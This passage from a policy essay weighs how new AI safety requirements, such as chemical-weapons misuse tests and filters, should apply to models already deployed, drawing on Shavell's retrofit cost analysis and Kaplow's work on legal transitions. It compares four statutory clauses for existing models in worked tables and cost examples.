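An exemption also affects release dates. Shavell pointed out that a firm might enter a harmful activity early to qualify for one. Suppose a law takes effect on 1 January 2028, and a developer could finish checking its new model that February. If the law exempts existing models indefinitely, the developer can skip some checks, release the model in December 2027 and never have to meet the requirement. If existing models must comply within a year, releasing early delays compliance by only 11 months. A legislature could remove even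 that advantage by giving the extra year only to models already on the market when it passed the law.

In other fields, existing products are often exempt from new rules only temporarily. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act beyond high-level overviews* criticises the EU's exemption for older high-risk AI systems because product safety laws generally set a delayed but fixed date for removing non-compliant products. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses a similar problem with AI chips that lack the features a regulator would need to check how people use them. It says those chips will probably keep working for years after new ones have such features, and cites the phase-outs of leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals. Both allowed several years for the change while new production met stricter standards.

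These examples support a transition period but not a permanent exemption, because stocks of old chips and leaded petrol eventually run out, whereas a model's weights can be used indefinitely.

Permanent exemptions still have political advantages. According to Grist's *Moving beyond vintage-differentiated regulation*, existing firms favour strict rules for new factories because the rules raise competitors' costs, and legislators can put most of the burden on factories nobody has built yet. The AI industry differs somewhat, because the same large developers supply both old and new models. But a company with several popular models already on the market would still gain an advantage over a newcomer with none.

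### When is a retrofit worth its cost?

Developers retire most hosted models within a year or two, so retrofitting them may be wasteful. Under Shavell's theory, a firm that already has a safety device should replace it only if the new one prevents enough additional harm to justify its cost. A new firm, which has no device to replace, should install the better one from the start.

In his example, a firm's existing device leaves a 7 per cent risk of an accident that would cause $700,000 of harm. A better device costs $20,000 and cuts the risk to 5 per cent. It would prevent only $14,000 of expected harm (2 per cent of $700,000), so the firm should keep the old device. If the accident would cause $900,000 of harm, the best device costs $22,000 and cuts the risk to 4 per cent. It would prevent $27,000 of expected harm, so the firm should replace the old device.

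Installation costs can change whether replacement is worthwhile. If fitting the $22,000 device costs another $8,000, the $30,000 total exceeds the $27,000 benefit and the firm should keep what it has. But if the firm is already renovating, installation might cost only $1,000, which would make replacement worthwhile again.

The same reasoning applies to a hosted model. Suppose, using invented figures, that an unfiltered model has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of helping someone cause $400 million of harm. Adding a filter costs $1.5 million and reduces the chance to 0.2 per cent, which prevents $1.2 million of expected harm a year, or $100,000 a month. The expected harm prevented exceeds the cost of the filter only if the model has more than 15 months left in service.

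| Existing model | Expected harm prevented before retirement | Worth $1.5 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, 8 months left | $0.8 million | No |
| No filter, 24 months left | $2.4 million | Yes |
| Older filter that already cuts the chance to 0.3 per cent, 24 months left | $0.8 million | No |
| No filter, 8 months left, possible harm of $40 billion | $80 million | Yes |

If the developer could build the filter into a new model for $500,000, the filter would be worthwhile after five months. A legislature could therefore reasonably require it for new models and exempt an old model with eight months of use left, unless the possible harm was very large. That old models soon retire is a good reason to exempt them from rules meant to prevent ordinary harms, but not from rules meant to prevent catastrophes.

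Nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe precisely enough to do this calculation for every model. Shavell acknowledged that governments often have to rely on averages and will sometimes exempt the wrong firms. A compliance period avoids some of these mistakes without any calculation. If existing models have 12 months to comply, a provider doesn't have to retrofit a model it will retire in eight months, but must retrofit one it will keep in use for 24 months.

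Shavell's argument for exemptions is weaker where a firm has taken no precautions before, because the new precaution then brings its full benefit rather than a small improvement on an old one. An exemption could still make sense if complying would cost existing firms much more than new ones. Many deployed models have safeguards, but these vary, and usually no law required them, so a legislature shouldn't assume an old model already has most of the protection it needs.

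The renovation example supports ending an exemption when a developer substantially modifies its model, because adding a safeguard is often cheaper when the developer is already training and testing a new version. But the prospect of losing an exemption can discourage useful changes. Shavell imagined a factory that cancels a staff cafeteria because the building work would end its exemption, and Nash and Revesz warned that such rules discourage some desirable modernisation. An AI developer might similarly put off a security improvement to keep its exemption.

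Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* describes a related problem. If a law exempts an original general-purpose model but not modified versions, a small company that adapts the model could be sued while the original developer remains exempt. The law firm feared that this would discourage companies from building on existing models. The EU has since reduced the problem by treating a company as a new provider only if its modification is very large. A law could also let developers fix security faults without losing an exemption, or avoid the problem by giving every existing model the same final deadline.

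### Does notice make the change fair?

Developers, customers and investors make plans under the existing law, and a new requirement can spoil those plans. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that this risk resembles other business risks. The government does not normally compensate a company that loses an investment because customers' tastes change. Kaplow thought that governments should generally leave companies to manage the risk of legal change too, because a company that expects relief has less reason to prepare.

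Shavell replied that when a safety standard requires a factory to install a particular smoke filter, the factory can't choose a worse one in the hope of a later exemption. He also thought regulators should grant exemptions only where replacing the old equipment would cost more than it was worth.

Kaplow has the better argument about most existing AI models, because their developers chose many of the safeguards themselves. A developer that expects future rules to cover its model has more reason than one expecting an exemption to keep training records, save the exact version and design the model so that a dangerous ability can be removed later. Such preparation has limits, so a law should still allow time to comply where the danger permits.

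Shavell thought exemptions unnecessary if firms had to pay for all the harm they caused, because each firm would then decide whether a retrofit was worthwhile. Liability alone is unlikely to be enough for AI, because a developer cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and it may not be held liable for what a stranger does with its model.

Customers who have built products on a model need it to stay stable, so a new requirement may hurt them even if the developer can easily comply. A hospital that has checked a model's summaries for errors will have to check them again if the provider changes the model, because the new version may be safer with weapons questions but worse at reading doctors' notes. Even adding a filter can disrupt work, as programmers found when Anthropic restored Fable 5.

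Notice only partly solves this problem. If a legislature gave a year's warning, the hospital would have more time to test a replacement than OpenAI and Anthropic normally promise before they retire a model. The law could also allow limited access afterwards for researchers who need to repeat an old experiment. Customers' need for stability justifies such measures, but providers already withdraw models for business reasons, and it would be odd to allow that while forbidding a legislature to require withdrawals for safety.

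An AI developer with three employees may not be able to afford a serious test for misuse, however much notice it gets. Congress faced a similar problem with toymakers in 2011. It told the Consumer Product Safety Commission to find cheaper ways to test products for manufacturers with no more than $1 million in annual sales, or to exempt them from independent testing if there was no practical alternative. The relief covered only products of which the manufacturer had made 7,500 or fewer in the previous year.

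Small-batch manufacturers still had to obey the lead limits. The CPSC could not relax testing for durable nursery products such as cribs, and it could withdraw the testing relief wherever full testing was reasonably necessary for health or safety. Congress also made it illegal to split production into small batches to avoid the tests.

A law on AI could similarly relax the testing procedure for small developers but keep the safety requirement, perhaps by having the regulator run the test at public expense. The size limits would need more care, because a tiny company can release a dangerous model that millions of people download, and limits based only on revenue could exempt it.

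Some old models no longer have a developer. A website that offers such a model could pay for the test or stop offering the model. Websites would sometimes drop a harmless model because nobody would pay to prove it safe. Peter Huber made the same complaint about screening new products. Public funding would help here too.

### One misuse test under four clauses

Suppose Congress passes a law on 1 January 2027 requiring general-purpose models to pass a test of whether they help people make chemical weapons. The law takes effect a year later. In June 2026, a developer released a model that has never undergone the test. The developer offers it as both a hosted service and a download, and plans to release an updated version in March 2028.

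The law defines supplying a model as giving someone a copy or letting them use it over a network. Congress is considering four clauses on existing models:

- Under a manufacture-date clause, the test applies only to models that developers finish training on or after 1 January 2028.
- Under a date-of-supply clause, nobody may supply an untested model from that day.
- The third clause is the same, but gives models already on the market on 1 January 2027 until 1 January 2029.
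- The fourth covers only new models unless a regulator finds that an older one poses an unreasonable risk. Its supplier then has at least 12 months to comply, as shops and child care centres do under the crib clause of 2011.

The March update changes the model enough to count as new under all four.

| | Manufacture date | Date of supply | Date of supply with compliance period | New models only, unless regulator finds unreasonable risk |
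|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, unchanged | Exempt indefinitely | Must pass by 1 January 2028 | Must pass by 1 January 2029 | Exempt until a finding, then at least 12 months |
| Its update of March 2028 | Must pass before release | Must pass before release | Must pass before release | Must pass before release |
| Original weights offered for download | Exempt indefinitely | Must pass by 1 January 2028 or come down | Must pass by 1 January 2029 or come down | Exempt until a finding, then at least 12 months |
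| Copy on a company's server, used to answer customers | Exempt indefinitely | Must pass by 1 January 2028 | Must pass by 1 January 2029 | Exempt until a finding, then at least 12 months |
| Copy on a laptop, for private use | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Under the manufacture-date clause, the developer must test the update but can keep supplying the untested original. If the update fails, the developer can cancel it. The clause also needs to define the date of manufacture carefully, because every download creates a new copy. If the law used the date of the copy instead of the date of training, it would cover almost everything the date-of-supply clause covers.

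The date-of-supply clause gives everyone a year's notice but treats old and new models alike. If the hosted model fails the test, its provider can add a filter and retest it. For the downloadable version, the developer would have to try unlearning or take the weights down.

Taking down a model's weights might bring little benefit if many people have already copied them. Removing the link would take the developer little effort, but companies that build on the model would lose their official source.

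The company running the model on its own server could use the developer's test result if the weights had passed without a filter. If the hosted service passed only because of its filter, the company would need its own filter. The law might not cover a company that let only its employees use the model, depending on whether Congress counted giving employees access as supplying the model.

The extra year in the third clause would help this company more than the developer. The developer knows the model well and may already have a filter for a newer model, whereas the company may first have to find someone who can test its copy. But until 2029 anyone could keep using the untested model to plan an attack, so the clause is safe only if the government can also act quickly in an emergency.

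The fourth clause relies most on the regulator. If the regulator found in March 2028 that the old model posed an unreasonable risk, the supplier would have until at least March 2029 to comply. Child care centres needed time to buy new cribs, but OpenAI replaced a faulty version of GPT-4o in about a day. A law on AI should therefore allow much shorter deadlines for hosted models.

The regulator may also have too little evidence to find that a deployed model is dangerous. New models would have to pass the test, but the regulator would have to prove without test results that an old one was dangerous. This is the double standard that Peter Huber criticised. Congress could reduce the problem by letting the regulator test any deployed model, or order its supplier to test it, before making a finding.

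*The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief* (Masur and Nash, 2010) noted that scholars had mostly asked when exemptions were justified and had said little about who should decide. A regulator can examine one model at a time and respond to new evidence faster than Congress, which took until 2011 to revise the lead limits. But a regulator may also be slow, understaffed or too close to the companies it regulates. Congress could cover old models by default and let the regulator exempt those that are safe or impractical to retrofit. The supplier, which knows more about the model than the regulator does, would then have to produce the evidence for an exemption.

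### Which clause suits which requirement?

The date-of-supply clause is best for outright bans and for duties that a provider can meet quickly. A provider doesn't need an extra year to stop offering an app for making sexual images of people without their consent, to start reporting serious incidents, or to tell users that they are talking to a machine. The law's ordinary notice period should be enough for these changes.

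For misuse tests and filters, it is usually better to apply new requirements by date of supply, with a compliance period. Six to 12 months would let providers retire many hosted models and test the others. The period should be shorter where the danger is greater, and a regulator should be able to suspend a model before it ends. For open-weight models, the clause should also cover the websites that distribute them and companies that run them for customers.

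A requirement about training data is different, because a developer can usually meet it only by training a new model. A manufacture-date clause is suitable if the requirement brings only a modest benefit, such as better records of where the data came from. If a model's training data has made it dangerous, the law should require a safe result instead of a particular way of training. A developer could then keep an old model in use by adding a filter that works.

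The fourth clause suits frequent revisions to a technical standard. If a test changes every six months, suppliers should not have to retest every old model each time for a slight improvement. Congress used similar reasoning for cribs. The regulator could still apply a revision to old models if it revealed a serious danger.

Private use of a model on a laptop should normally be exempt from all these requirements. Enforcing them would mean searching people's computers, and most owners could not run the tests. Someone who uses a model to plan an attack can be prosecuted under criminal law.

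Several findings could change these judgements. If regulators tested a good sample of old models and almost none failed, testing the rest might not be worth the cost, and the fourth clause would be better for misuse tests too. A shortage of qualified testers would be a reason to allow a longer compliance period or to test the most widely used models first. If providers began keeping old models in service for five years instead of one or two, even a manufacture-date clause for modest requirements would need an end date.

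The effect of applying new safety requirements to deployed models depends mostly on what users do after a model is withdrawn. If most switch to a hosted model with better safeguards, the public is safer. But if the people most likely to cause harm switch to unfiltered copies that no supplier controls, the rule could inconvenience everyone else and prevent very little harm. A regulator could begin to find out by tracking where users go when providers retire models for business reasons, which already happens several times a year.
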